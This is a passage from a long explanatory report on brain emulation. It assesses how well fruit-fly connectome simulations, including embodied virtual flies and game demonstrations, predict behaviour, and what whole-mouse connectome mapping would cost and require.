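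However, the method needs a task. Detecting motion is an obvious one for part of the visual system, but nobody can specify a similar goal for most of the fly's brain. Success at an arbitrary task would also show little about how that brain works, because *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) trains a network with fly wiring on problems that flies have never faced.

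Both 2024 models assume that, for the same pair of cell types, ten synapses have exactly twice the effect of five, a weakness that later recordings have exposed. *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (Currier and Clandinin, 2025) measured the visual responses of 91 cell types and compared them with predictions from the connectome. Strong connections had more influence than their share of synapses would suggest. The predictions were accurate for some properties, such as which orientation a cell prefers, but surprisingly poor for others, such as how much of the visual field it responds to. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Clandinin compares connectome simulations to a pointillist painting, in which the overall picture may be right even though an individual dot means little.

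### Controls with shuffled wiring

If a model works just as well with scrambled wiring, the connectome contributes little to its success. Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection weights, preserving only their overall distribution. Sugar then activated MN9 in 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all simulations using the real connectome. The difference is large, but this shuffle could also change each neuron's total input. A stricter control preserves each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections and changes only its partners.

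In trained models, the real wiring has done much worse against the stricter control. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) trained a visual network of the kind Lappalainen and colleagues built. The real wiring beat simple random graphs but had no advantage over five networks rewired in the stricter way. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) reports that Dhiman reached much the same conclusion in 2026. In that study, most of the real wiring's lead disappeared once all the networks started training from the same random values.

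Other circuits give similar results. In a pilot experiment by Yad and Nabila, compass networks retained a heading over 40 time steps as well with 70 percent of their connections moved as with real wiring. In Liu's odor-learning model, the real wiring almost completely failed to learn the task at the mix of active cells that imaging suggests, while two kinds of shuffled wiring learned it with 34 and 28 percent of the combinations of unmeasured properties.

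The fly's wiring may still matter despite these results, because training can compensate for neurons being connected to the wrong partners. A task score therefore mostly measures what the network can learn. Lappalainen and colleagues have better evidence in the match between each model cell and its real counterpart, which a good task score on shuffled wiring doesn't explain. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) uses an untrained model of a fly larva's brain. It finds that the number and strength of connections determine the overall size of the response, while the exact wiring determines where each input goes. This helps explain why connectomes are good at predicting which senses reach which muscles.

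### The same settings in another fly

The most thorough test of the approach taken by Shiu and colleagues uses a different fly. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) loaded the BANC connectome, which includes the nerve cord, into the same equations with the same parameter values. They tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, wrote down the pass mark for each beforehand, and repeated every test on a network rewired in the stricter way.

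Seven of the 15 passed on the original network and failed on the rewired one, as they should if the exact wiring matters. They included the response to sugar, its suppression by bitter taste, and the path from neurons that detect a looming object to the giant fiber, a large neuron that triggers the escape jump. Two of the seven are doubtful. Both involve steering neurons, and Minnick and colleagues counted them as passing because the neurons increased the drive to the legs on their own side. In a real fly, at least one of the two turns the animal by shortening the steps on that side.

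Four pathways failed and four more gave partial or ambiguous results, often for reasons that reveal something about the connectome. For example, the simulated giant fiber didn't activate the jump muscle's motor neuron because the real neurons communicate mainly through gap junctions, which the connectome omits. The pathway worked once the researchers added a connection by hand. Across the tests, a pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 percent of its target's input synapses. Experimenters could use this as a rule of thumb, but the exact cutoff depends on the model's settings.

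The model of the second fly passed the sugar test only weakly. Shiu and colleagues had set the strength of a synapse so that MN9 would fire strongly when the sugar neurons fired at 100 Hz. With the same setting in the second fly, MN9 didn't fire at all at 100 Hz and fired at only 1.9 Hz when the input rose to 200 Hz. Water taste alone didn't activate MN9, although it does in thirsty flies and in the original model. Some of this may come from how software counted the synapses. BANC, for example, has about a fifth as many output synapses per odor-coding Kenyon cell as an earlier map of another fly. A value tuned to one map may therefore need retuning for another, even within a species.

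The model made more serious errors with smell. A real odor activates 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells, but in the model any odor activated about 68 percent of them, and largely the same ones. The activity also continued after the odor was gone. The main cause was a loop of excitatory connections early in the smell pathway. When the researchers cut one class of synapse in that loop to 15 percent of its original strength, the response fell into the normal range.

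The image classifier made the problem worse by mislabeling APL, a large neuron that normally keeps the Kenyon cells quiet by releasing GABA. It labeled APL as releasing acetylcholine, so in the model APL excited the Kenyon cells. Correcting the label helped less than weakening the loop, but the error shows how misreading a single neuron can affect thousands of others.

### Background activity, internal state and learning

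Every neuron in the model by Shiu and colleagues is silent until someone activates part of the network. They warn that inhibition therefore has no effect on a neuron that isn't already receiving excitation, which explains one of their wrong predictions. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, apparently because it inhibits a second inhibitory neuron, which then stops inhibiting a third neuron that drives MN9. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing and the model predicts no effect.

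The lack of background activity also makes some of the successes easier. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron weak random input at 2 Hz, the model no longer passed the sugar response test. The escape pathway still worked, and some steering neurons began to slow the legs on their own side, as they do in flies. Realistic background activity would therefore fix some predictions and spoil others, and modelers can't get that activity right just by adding noise.

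Whole-brain recordings would help, but so far they match the wiring mainly at a coarse scale. Okuno et al. (2025) report that an earlier comparison, which divided the fly's brain into 37 regions, found a correlation of 0.74 between how strongly regions are connected and how closely their activity rises and falls together. In their own analysis, the match got worse as the regions got smaller. Some modelers are now working on spontaneous activity directly. *ApproxBrain* (2026) cites a connectome-constrained model that identifies neurons and synapses that sustain this activity.

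The model also lacks internal states such as thirst and hunger. A thirsty fly and one that has just drunk have the same wiring diagram but react differently to water. Shiu and colleagues note that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the neurons they connect to, so a modeler could imitate it by changing the input, but hunger wouldn't arise in the model on its own. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, which carry many such signals. It failed to predict that a cell type called Usnea matters for sugar feeding. When the team disabled a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, so it probably works through neuropeptides, which the connectome doesn't show.

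The connections also never change, so the model can't learn. Adriane Otopalik, a neuroscientist at Janelia, considers this a basic objection. She told The Transmitter that change with experience is "what makes a brain a brain".

Shiu and colleagues don't expect their model's absolute firing rates to be accurate, and they look only for broad differences between conditions. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, goes further and argues that such simple models can make predictions only about populations of neurons, not single cells. That seems too strict, since the model correctly predicted the effect of activating many individual cell types. But accurate predictions about feeding don't guarantee accurate predictions about other behaviors. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil et al., 2024) suggests that activity in the fly's brain is best described as many small, largely independent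 circuits. If so, a model can be right about taste and still be badly wrong about smell, as the second fly showed.

So far, the wiring and predicted transmitters have been enough to forecast the results of many new perturbations in two reflex circuits. No worm model has a comparable record in live animals. The fly model still isn't a minimal brain emulation, because it gives every cell type the same properties.

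More computing power would not fix any of these problems. Shiu and colleagues needed about five minutes on a single processor thread to simulate one second of brain activity, and ran 30 such simulations for each experiment. Specialized chips can also run networks of this size. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) repeats part of the sugar experiment on Intel's brain-inspired chips, and *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons onto one reprogrammable chip. Zanichelli and colleagues write that a single graphics processor can now simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system.

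The sugar experiment takes little compute to simulate, because the average neuron fires only about once every ten seconds. Background activity of 10 Hz would produce about a hundred times as many spikes. Memory is not an obstacle, because BANC's 11.75 million connections would take up less than 100 megabytes at eight bytes each.

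## Fly brain models connected to virtual bodies

When researchers tested fly brain models on feeding and grooming, they chose the input and read the output. In a living fly, the output also changes the input, because every step alters what the fly sees, smells and touches. An embodied fly model reproduces this closed loop, as BAAIWorm does for the worm.

Errors can accumulate in such a loop. Suppose a virtual fly walking toward food drifts 5 degrees to the left every second. If it ignores its senses, it will be 50 degrees off course after 10 seconds. If it steers back at a rate of half its error per second, the error levels off at 10 degrees. With a correction half as strong, the error levels off at 20 degrees, and the fly will probably still find the food. But if it steers at the original rate in the wrong direction, the error passes 100 degrees in under 5 seconds. Reaching the food therefore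 shows that a model responds in the right direction, but it is poor evidence that the response has the right strength.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly that walks toward slices of banana, stops to clean off dust, walks on and begins to eat. The company's announcement called this the first "multi-behavior brain upload". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post from March 10, describes the work much more modestly, as an integration of existing brain and body models.

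The brain model connects to the virtual body mostly through a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord.

| Part | What Eon used | Where its settings came from |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | The whole-brain model by Shiu and colleagues | Earlier measurements, plus one value tuned to feeding |
| Vision | The visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues | Training on motion detection |
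| Senses to brain | Stimulation of taste neurons and of touch neurons in the antennae | Eon's own choices |
| Brain to body | DNa01 and DNa02 for steering, oDN1 for forward speed, antennal descending neurons for grooming, the motor neuron MN9 for feeding | Eon's own choices |
| Leg movements | Slightly modified controllers from NeuroMechFly, a published model of the fly's body | Training to imitate real flies |
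| Body | NeuroMechFly, with 87 joints | An X-ray scan of a real fly |

The program passes signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds, which Eon says may be too slow for some behaviors. A fly's wings beat about three times in that period. The brain model receives the visual model's output, but Eon calls this output somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the virtual fly does.

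The brain model therefore influences when the fly turns, speeds up, grooms or eats, but not how it moves its legs. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. This is reasonable engineering, but an emulation also has to include the mechanisms that produce the leg movements.

Setting the link by hand can also hide errors. Eon's steering presumably turns the fly toward the side where DNa01 and DNa02 are more active, as real flies do. When Minnick and colleagues let signals from DNa02 reach the legs through the nerve cord's own wiring, the virtual fly turned the wrong way unless other input kept the network active.

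Eon's post lists other limitations. The model includes few senses and only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons. It largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning, and the team had not yet connected the escape response to the body. Eon says the results don't prove that structure alone can reproduce the fly's full range of behavior. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

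Calling this system an "upload" is misleading. The virtual fly produces several behaviors, but the brain model had already produced the neural commands for feeding and grooming before it was connected to a body. Nobody has shown that the model retains anything the original fly learned.

Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. This is plausible for walking, since the trained controllers can already walk and only need a signal to move forward. It is less plausible for feeding, because Shiu and colleagues found that sugar almost never activated MN9 after they shuffled the connection weights. Eon's post reports no test with shuffled wiring, so it is hard to tell how much of the foraging depends on the connectome.

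Bing Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington showed how little a connectome may contribute to realistic movement in a virtual body. They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and used deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to convert the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The resulting "digital sphinx" walked realistically, although worms have no legs. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, while Eon describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. Both accounts may be correct, because reinforcement learning can train a controller to imitate an animal.

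### Maps that include the nerve cord

Eon needed separate leg controllers because the FlyWire map covers the fly's brain but not its nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings and the circuits that produce the rhythm of walking. Even headless flies can walk, according to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) used the cord's wiring to identify a circuit that could generate the walking rhythm. A brain-only model can supply commands to start, stop or turn, but it lacks the circuits that convert them into leg movements.

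Earlier maps of the fly brain and nerve cord came from different flies. About 1,300 descending neurons run from the brain to the cord and about 1,800 ascending neurons run back, but researchers had matched only a minority of them between the separate maps. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, Nature, June 2026) maps the brain and cord of a single female fly. This map, the BANC connectome, contains 155,916 neurons. A team of 155 people spent 38.6 person-years proofreading it over about three and a half years.

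Bates and colleagues also used the map to estimate how strongly each neuron influences the others. Motor neurons receive their strongest influence from sensory neurons in the same part of the body, and weaker connections through the neck link these local loops. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist on the team, compared earlier connectomes to "a brain in a vat" and said the local loops probably drive most actions. If she is right, a brain-only model leaves out the immediate cause of most of the fly's movements. But the estimates come from anatomy, and researchers still have to test the loops in living flies.

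*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in *Cell* in September, maps a male fly's brain and nerve cord. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* puts the map at 166,700 neurons. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), reports 166,691 and estimates that proofreading took 44 person-years.

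Both maps include nearly every neuron in the central nervous system, but far from every connection. Only 18 percent of the synapses that software detected in BANC have an identified neuron on both sides, compared with 40.1 percent in the male map. Most of the gaps are on the receiving side. The gaps matter less if they affect all neurons about equally, because modelers can then compensate by strengthening each remaining synapse. Some evidence suggests they do, since Bates and colleagues found that relative synapse counts between cell types agree well with those in other maps.

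The absolute synapse counts differ a lot, however. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) simulated both maps, using about 42 million synapses for the female and 124 million for the male. The male's synapses had to be made about a third weaker to keep sugar from activating too much of the network.

### Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber

The finished male map came out on September 3. Two days later Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a simulation of it controlling a fly in the video game Minecraft. According to Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026), events in the game stimulate the simulated neurons, whose activity influences whether the fly takes off, grooms itself or looks for food. The fly's behavior comes from both the wiring and rules that people designed. *Google mapped the brain and nervous system of a fruit fly* (Bentley, 2026) reported on September 10 that programmers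 had also connected the map to Doom, Super Mario 64 and Beat Saber.

Gizmodo's *Google mapped a fruit fly's brain* (2026) describes the Doom project, in which each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons and a program converts neural activity into the game's controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons. In a living fly, such neurons help teach the animal what to avoid by weakening certain synapses. In a simulation, they can do this only if the programmer has added a rule for changing the synapses; otherwise they merely excite their targets. The Super Mario demonstration was less impressive, with Mario jumping and repeatedly bumping into walls.

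The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the source code behind the demonstrations and, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), concludes that most of those whose code he found do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly acknowledged that it was overtrained on one track and couldn't play others, so it was not relying much on what it saw. Other projects train a flexible program on top of the connectome, or run the training through the connectome itself. Mineault likes these projects but considers the connectome incidental to them. He writes that getting a full loop to work in an intact connectome "remains a research-grade problem".

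A trained layer can do so much because almost any complex network produces signals it can use. ESA's *The Connectome of a Fly as a Computational Reservoir* (2024) describes reservoir computing, in which a fixed network, the reservoir, transforms its inputs and retains them briefly, and a simple trained layer converts the network's activity into an answer. A fly connectome can be the reservoir, but engineers normally use a random network. Even a simple trained layer connecting the male map's 815 motor neurons to six game controls would have 4,890 adjustable weights, which could be enough to memorize a song.

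If programmers can connect a new brain map to a game within two days, a moving virtual animal gives forecasters little information beyond the fact that the map exists.

### Questions for an embodied model

A viewer can learn much more from a demonstration by asking three questions:

- What did the designers train or set by hand, and could that part produce the behavior without the connectome?
- Does the behavior disappear if they shuffle the wiring, repeat any training and change nothing else?
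- Does the behavior hold up in a setting that played no part in the training or tuning?

Repeating the training is important. A readout trained on the real network will usually fail on a shuffled one simply because the signals it learned to use have moved. The digital sphinx avoided this problem because Brunton's team trained its motor layer on the worm's network from the start.

With only five shuffled networks for comparison, the real network has a one in three chance of scoring highest or lowest of the six even if the wiring makes no difference. One such result is therefore weak evidence, but agreement across several measures and both flies is much stronger.

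### Navigation with an untrained connectome

Minnick and colleagues' October study seemed to pass all three tests. They ran BANC in the NeuroMechFly body without training any part of it. Odors and looming objects stimulated the appropriate sensory neurons. A built-in walking controller produced the steps, and the leg motor neurons set their size. Twenty virtual flies, each with different random input, searched nine walled arenas containing 32 odor sources.

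The flies reached 95 percent of the sources with the real wiring and 18 percent with shuffled wiring. When the researchers disabled the mushroom body, which learns odors, the flies reached 11 percent. A random walk at the same speed reached 7 percent. The flies also relied on sensory feedback. When the researchers rotated each fly's starting direction by 30 degrees and replayed its earlier leg commands, ignoring its senses, the flies reached 2 percent of the sources. Flies that started with the same rotation but could respond to what they sensed reached 94 percent.

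However, a hand-written rule, not the network, set the direction of each turn. The rule compared the odor on the fly's two sides and shortened the steps on the side with the stronger odor, which turned the fly toward the source. The network only set how strongly the rule acted, through a number called the valence, which is the balance between mushroom body neurons that promote approach and those that promote avoidance. The valence was 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with shuffled wiring.

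The rule is extremely sensitive to differences in odor between the two sides. When the odor is 0.2 percent stronger on one side, the rule shortens the steps on that side by 70 percent at a valence of 1.41 and by 7 percent at a valence of 0.11. The network receives almost no information about direction from this difference, because the smell neurons fire at about 120.2 spikes a second on one side and 119.8 on the other.

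Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment from its description and tested the odor rule directly. With the real wiring and the rule on, the rebuilt fly reached 22.8 of the 32 sources. Without the rule, it reached 1.9, the same as a random walk, even though the network still produced its full valence. The table shows the results with the rule on.

| Sources reached, out of 32 | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring | Mushroom body disabled |
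|---|---|---|---|
| Network supplies the valence | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Valence fixed at 1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

Once the valence was fixed, the real wiring had no advantage. The rebuild's success rate was well below the original's, so the two may differ in ways that matter. But Minnick and colleagues got a similar result when they fixed the valence in a smaller arena, where flies with shuffled wiring reached an average of 2.55 of 3 sources. They acknowledge that their experiments do not show that the connectome computes the turn.

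The shuffling test can show that the network supplies a necessary signal, but not that the signal is complicated. Designers should therefore also replace the network's output with a constant. If the behavior persists, the network's contribution was small.

Some results don't depend on the odor rule. Minnick and colleagues switched off every steering rule and stimulated the descending neuron DNa01 on one side at a time. The simulated fly turned 116 degrees to the left when they stimulated the left neuron and 150 degrees to the right when they stimulated the right one, which matches real flies. With shuffled wiring, it turned left whichever side they stimulated. DNa02, another important steering neuron, did not produce the same clear pattern under these conditions.

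The researchers also added a learning rule that weakened certain mushroom body synapses when an odor coincided with a simulated punishment. After six training episodes, the valence had fallen from 1.41 to −0.33, and none of the 20 flies reached the odor source, which all of them had reached before training. But punishment without the odor had almost the same effect, because of the runaway activity in the model's smell circuit. After the researchers weakened the synapses causing it, only flies that had received the odor and punishment together avoided the source. The learning is more convincing than the steering because the network itself determines whether the valence changes sign, although the researchers still had to supply the learning rule and the punishment signal and correct one part of the smell circuit.

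### Reflexes without walking

Muñoz Arias also ran both maps in virtual bodies to see what the wiring could do without hand-written rules. Sugar on the mouthparts triggered proboscis extension in all five runs with each map. MN9 stopped firing when connections were shuffled broadly, but kept firing when neurons exchanged connections only with others of their own cell type. Feeding therefore seems to require connections between the right types of neuron, not between particular individual cells. This is encouraging for generic models, which could reproduce such a behavior without copying one fly exactly.

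Sugar under the feet makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it did not activate MN9 with either map. According to Eon's post, leg contact with sugar can trigger feeding in its virtual fly. It would be useful to know whether that signal enters through the neurons that serve the legs in real flies or through those that serve the mouth.

A simple leg reflex is the best example of a behavior that holds up in new settings. When something pushes a fly's leg joint, sensors in the leg activate motor neurons that resist the push. The reflex reduced the joint's late movement to 73 percent of its level with the motors off when using the male map, and to 88 percent when using the female map. Muñoz Arias then replaced the simulated muscles with springs, electric motors and mixtures of different parts, while keeping the connectome fixed. The reflex still worked in 39 of 40 combinations. In most tests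 with shuffled wiring, the real network resisted the push better than every shuffled one.

The fly could not walk with either map. The wiring could not hold the body up, and with all six legs on the ground the fly took uncoordinated steps and tipped over. Leg circuits produced a regular rhythm only after Muñoz Arias replaced the spiking neurons with a smoother model based on the work of Pugliese and colleagues, and even then the legs did not coordinate. In flight, simulated muscles driven by the motor neurons could beat the wings, but the fly tipped past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. A trained flight controller kept it in the air, and signals from the connectome could then steer it. Eon's arrangement is much the same, in that the connectome sends commands to a controller that already works.

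More computing power or programming effort would probably not be enough to make the fly walk. The study used about 1,700 processor-core hours and no graphics chips, and Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the code. Muñoz Arias suggests that synapse counts may be a poor guide to the strength of connections, and notes that the model omits neuromodulators and most gap junctions. The virtual body may also be part of the problem. In free flight, its rotation slows by half in about half a wingbeat, compared with about two wingbeats for a real fly, so even a perfect copy of the fly's nervous system might have difficulty controlling it.

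## The mouse as the first mammalian milestone

Researchers can't yet make a virtual fly walk using only its connectome, even though they have mapped nearly every neuron in the fly's central nervous system. Mouse modelers are at an earlier stage, with a synapse-level map of about 0.2 percent of the brain. Most of the rest lies too deep for a microscope to record single neurons in a living mouse.

### What changes at 70 million neurons

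Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the adult mouse brain has 63 to 70 million neurons. About 52 million are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, and 8.6 million are in the neocortex, the layered outer sheet that handles much of a mammal's perception and planning. Fish and flies have no neocortex. A model could therefore include three-quarters of a mouse's neurons and no cortex. The human brain has a similar imbalance, with about 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cortex.

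Learning shapes far more of a mouse's behavior than a fly's. Mice find their way around places they have explored, live in dominance hierarchies and remember good and bad experiences. Even genetically identical mice in standard laboratory conditions show lasting differences in how anxious, exploratory or sociable they are. Some of these differences presumably come from experience and persist in the synapses so, as with zebrafish, modelers can't easily use one animal's wiring to fill gaps in another's.

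### A cubic millimeter of visual cortex

The largest dataset that combines wiring and activity in a mammal comes from MICrONS, a consortium with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the consortium recorded activity in a block of one mouse's brain measuring 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimeters, and then mapped its wiring. The block's volume is close to the cubic millimeter that Crick had said it was no use asking for.

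The mouse stood on a treadmill with its head fixed and watched clips from films, sports videos and computer-generated scenes. Its excitatory neurons carried a calcium indicator, and a microscope filmed them in 14 sessions of about 84 minutes each. Each session captured about 8,200 neurons on average. The total from all the sessions was some 75,000, though Zanichelli and colleagues write that the consortium recorded that many simultaneously. Researchers can compare how two neurons from different sessions responded to the same clip, but they can't tell whether the two were active at the same moment.

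A machine then cut the tissue into almost 28,000 slices, each 40 nanometers thick. People watched it around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes took about six months to image the slices. Software detected 524 million synapses in the images. Comparison with a sample marked by hand suggests that 96 percent of these detections are real and that the software found 89 percent of the synapses present. According to MICrONS Explorer, the project's data site, the block contains an estimated 120,000 neurons.

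Very few of those neurons have a corrected axon, the long fiber that carries a neuron's output. By September 2024 people and programs had made more than a million edits, but only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, many of them still incomplete. Zanichelli and colleagues count more than 1,700 as of January 2025, about 1.4 percent of the neurons in the block. MICrONS Explorer still listed the January 2025 version as the latest public release in August 2026. The software traced dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's input, much more accurately. Where it traced an input to a particular cell body, it chose the right one 99 percent of the time. For most synapses in the block, then, researchers can identify the neuron that receives the signal but not the one that sends it.

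Bae and colleagues describe a neuron near the surface of the cortex whose finished axon makes 1,412 synapses in the block. Researchers can trace 1,053 of these synapses to individual receiving cells, including 365 to neurons that the team has matched to activity recordings. The remaining 359 synapses end on fragments that nobody has attached to a neuron. Connections to and from the rest of the brain are missing because those axons extend beyond the block.

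### What the wiring revealed about function

The corrected axons were still enough to reveal a general pattern. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that excitatory neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, even when they are in different layers or visual areas. Earlier experiments had found this "like-to-like" pattern in the primary visual cortex, but nobody knew how widely it applied. To test it, researchers trained an artificial neural network to predict each recorded neuron's response to any video, used it to work out what the neuron responds to, and compared connected pairs with unconnected ones.

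A rule like this could help modelers infer function from structure. As a made-up example, suppose half of all neurons prefer vertical edges and half prefer horizontal ones, and that pairs with the same preference connect 12 percent of the time while other pairs connect 8 percent of the time. A single connection is then weak evidence, because two connected neurons share a preference only 60 percent of the time. But if modelers knew the preferences of 100 neurons that connect to an unrecorded one, going with the majority would give the right answer about 97 percent of the time, provided each connection was independent of the others. Researchers would first have to find out what those 100 neurons respond to, which they can do in the visual cortex but not in most of the mouse's brain.

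The network used for this kind of work predicts neural activity well. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a version whose core was trained on data from several mice. Zanichelli and colleagues report that when researchers froze this core and retrained only the input and output stages for a new mouse, the network predicted activity better than one trained on that mouse alone. But the network contains no measured wiring. Researchers have used it to relate neurons' activity to their anatomy, whereas an emulation has to predict activity from anatomy.

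### From one cubic millimeter to 450

Two American projects are trying to map blocks of up to 10 cubic millimeters, each 2 to 3 percent of a mouse brain. Both began under BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million program that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023. A Harvard-led team that includes Google chose the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Changes in NIH priorities seem to have disrupted its $33 million project in early 2025, but that September, Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that the technical work appeared to be continuing. The Allen Institute leads the other project, which covers parts of the loop connecting the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus. As of December 2026, neither team appears to have announced a finished scan.

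The Allen Institute's five-year project uses two 91-beam electron microscopes to image a block of mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 such microscopes could image a whole mouse brain in the same time. That may be too few, because the whole brain has about 45 times the volume of the block and would need about 90 microscopes at the same pace.

Other projects are also working on parts of the brain. UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a British plan to buy a multibeam microscope, but its mouse work would cover only some areas beneath the cortex. The most detailed plan for a whole mouse brain is *Scaling up connectomics*, published in 2023 by Wellcome, a British research charity. It recommends a complete connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, but it is not a funded project to produce one.

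### The cost of a whole mouse connectome

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives Wellcome's main cost estimates and says the work could take up to 17 years. Payne's *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024) adds a figure for aligning the images and tracing the neurons. Payne works at E11 Bio, a nonprofit that develops cheaper mapping methods.

| Stage | Estimate based on Wellcome's report | Proposed way to reduce it |
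|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for five years | Swell the tissue and use light microscopes |
| Alignment and automatic tracing | About $800 million over two years | More efficient tracing software |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion and about 100,000 person-years | More accurate software and molecular barcodes |

The proofreading estimate is plausible given how long proofreading takes in MICrONS. Extending and correcting an axon there takes 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. At one week per axon, the mouse's neocortex alone would take more than 160,000 person-years to proofread.

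Better software has probably reduced that figure the most. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tracing system Google released in 2025, allows proofreading at about 67,200 cubic micrometers an hour. If that means an hour of human work, proofreading a whole mouse brain would take about 3,300 person-years, roughly a thirtieth of Wellcome's estimate. At the labor costs that estimate implies, the work would cost between $230 million and $700 million. Consistent with this, Zanichelli and colleagues judge that proofreading now costs about as much as imaging.

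Expansion microscopy could make imaging cheaper by replacing electron microscopes with light microscopes. Technicians infuse the tissue with a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue's molecules apart. The LICONN method expands tissue about 16-fold and resolves details of roughly 20 nanometers sideways and 50 in depth, enough to trace densely packed neurons. It took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that one microscope could cover about 1.3 cubic millimeters a year at this rate. Imaging a whole mouse brain would take one microscope about 350 years, or 350 microscopes about one year.

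Faster microscopes exist, but not yet at this resolution. ExA-SPIM has imaged entire mouse brains in 24 hours per color, but its images resolve only about 250 nanometers sideways and 750 in depth, which is too coarse to trace every neuron. It records about 56 times as many voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second as LICONN did. If a microscope could match that rate at LICONN's resolution, imaging a mouse brain would take about six microscope-years.

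Another way to address the proofreading problem is to label each neuron with a barcode before tracing it. E11 Bio's method, PRISM, uses viruses to make each neuron produce a random combination of 18 proteins, which serves as its barcode. Technicians expand the tissue, then stain and photograph the proteins in several rounds. If an axon disappears from the images and reappears hundreds of micrometers away, software can match the two pieces by their barcodes. In a test on mouse hippocampus, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than it was with single-color staining.

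Eighteen proteins allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. Even if all combinations were equally likely, about 37 percent of the 120,000 neurons in a block like the MICrONS one would share a barcode with at least one other neuron. Shared barcodes cause confusion only where neurons with the same barcode run close together. Keeping the share below 1 percent across a whole mouse brain would take about 33 proteins, and the staining would have to reveal each one reliably.

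Payne's plan calls for increasing the volume roughly tenfold every year. In July 2026, E11 Bio's home page still featured a sparse set of neurons from a hundredth of a cubic millimeter. That is the same volume as in the published test, and a mouse brain is about 45,000 times larger.

University of Illinois' *RNA barcodes enable high-speed mapping of connections in the brain* (2026) describes Connectome-seq, a newer method that labels neurons with RNA barcodes and sequences them to identify connections, instead of tracing axons through images. Researchers have already used it to find connections between cell types that weren't known to be directly linked, and its developers hope to map the whole mouse brain eventually. But a list of connections would not by itself show the neurons' shapes or the sizes of their synapses, which modelers may need to infer how the neurons behave.

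Schons thinks expansion, barcodes and PATHFINDER together could produce a whole mouse connectome for $100 million. That seems possible only if they eliminate most of the human work that PATHFINDER still requires. The estimate is also a projection from very small samples, since nobody has reported a finished scan of a whole mouse brain at synaptic resolution.

### How much of a living brain researchers can record

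Money and better software can speed up mapping, because dead tissue can be imaged over years. Recording has a harder limit because brain tissue scatters light, so less of it reaches the microscope's focus at greater depths. Two-photon microscopy, the usual method in mice, is especially affected because its signal depends on the square of the light's intensity. If scattering halves the light every 0.15 millimeters, the signal falls to a quarter over the same distance, and at 1.5 millimeters it is about a millionth of its surface value. A stronger laser can compensate for some of the loss, but it also heats the tissue.

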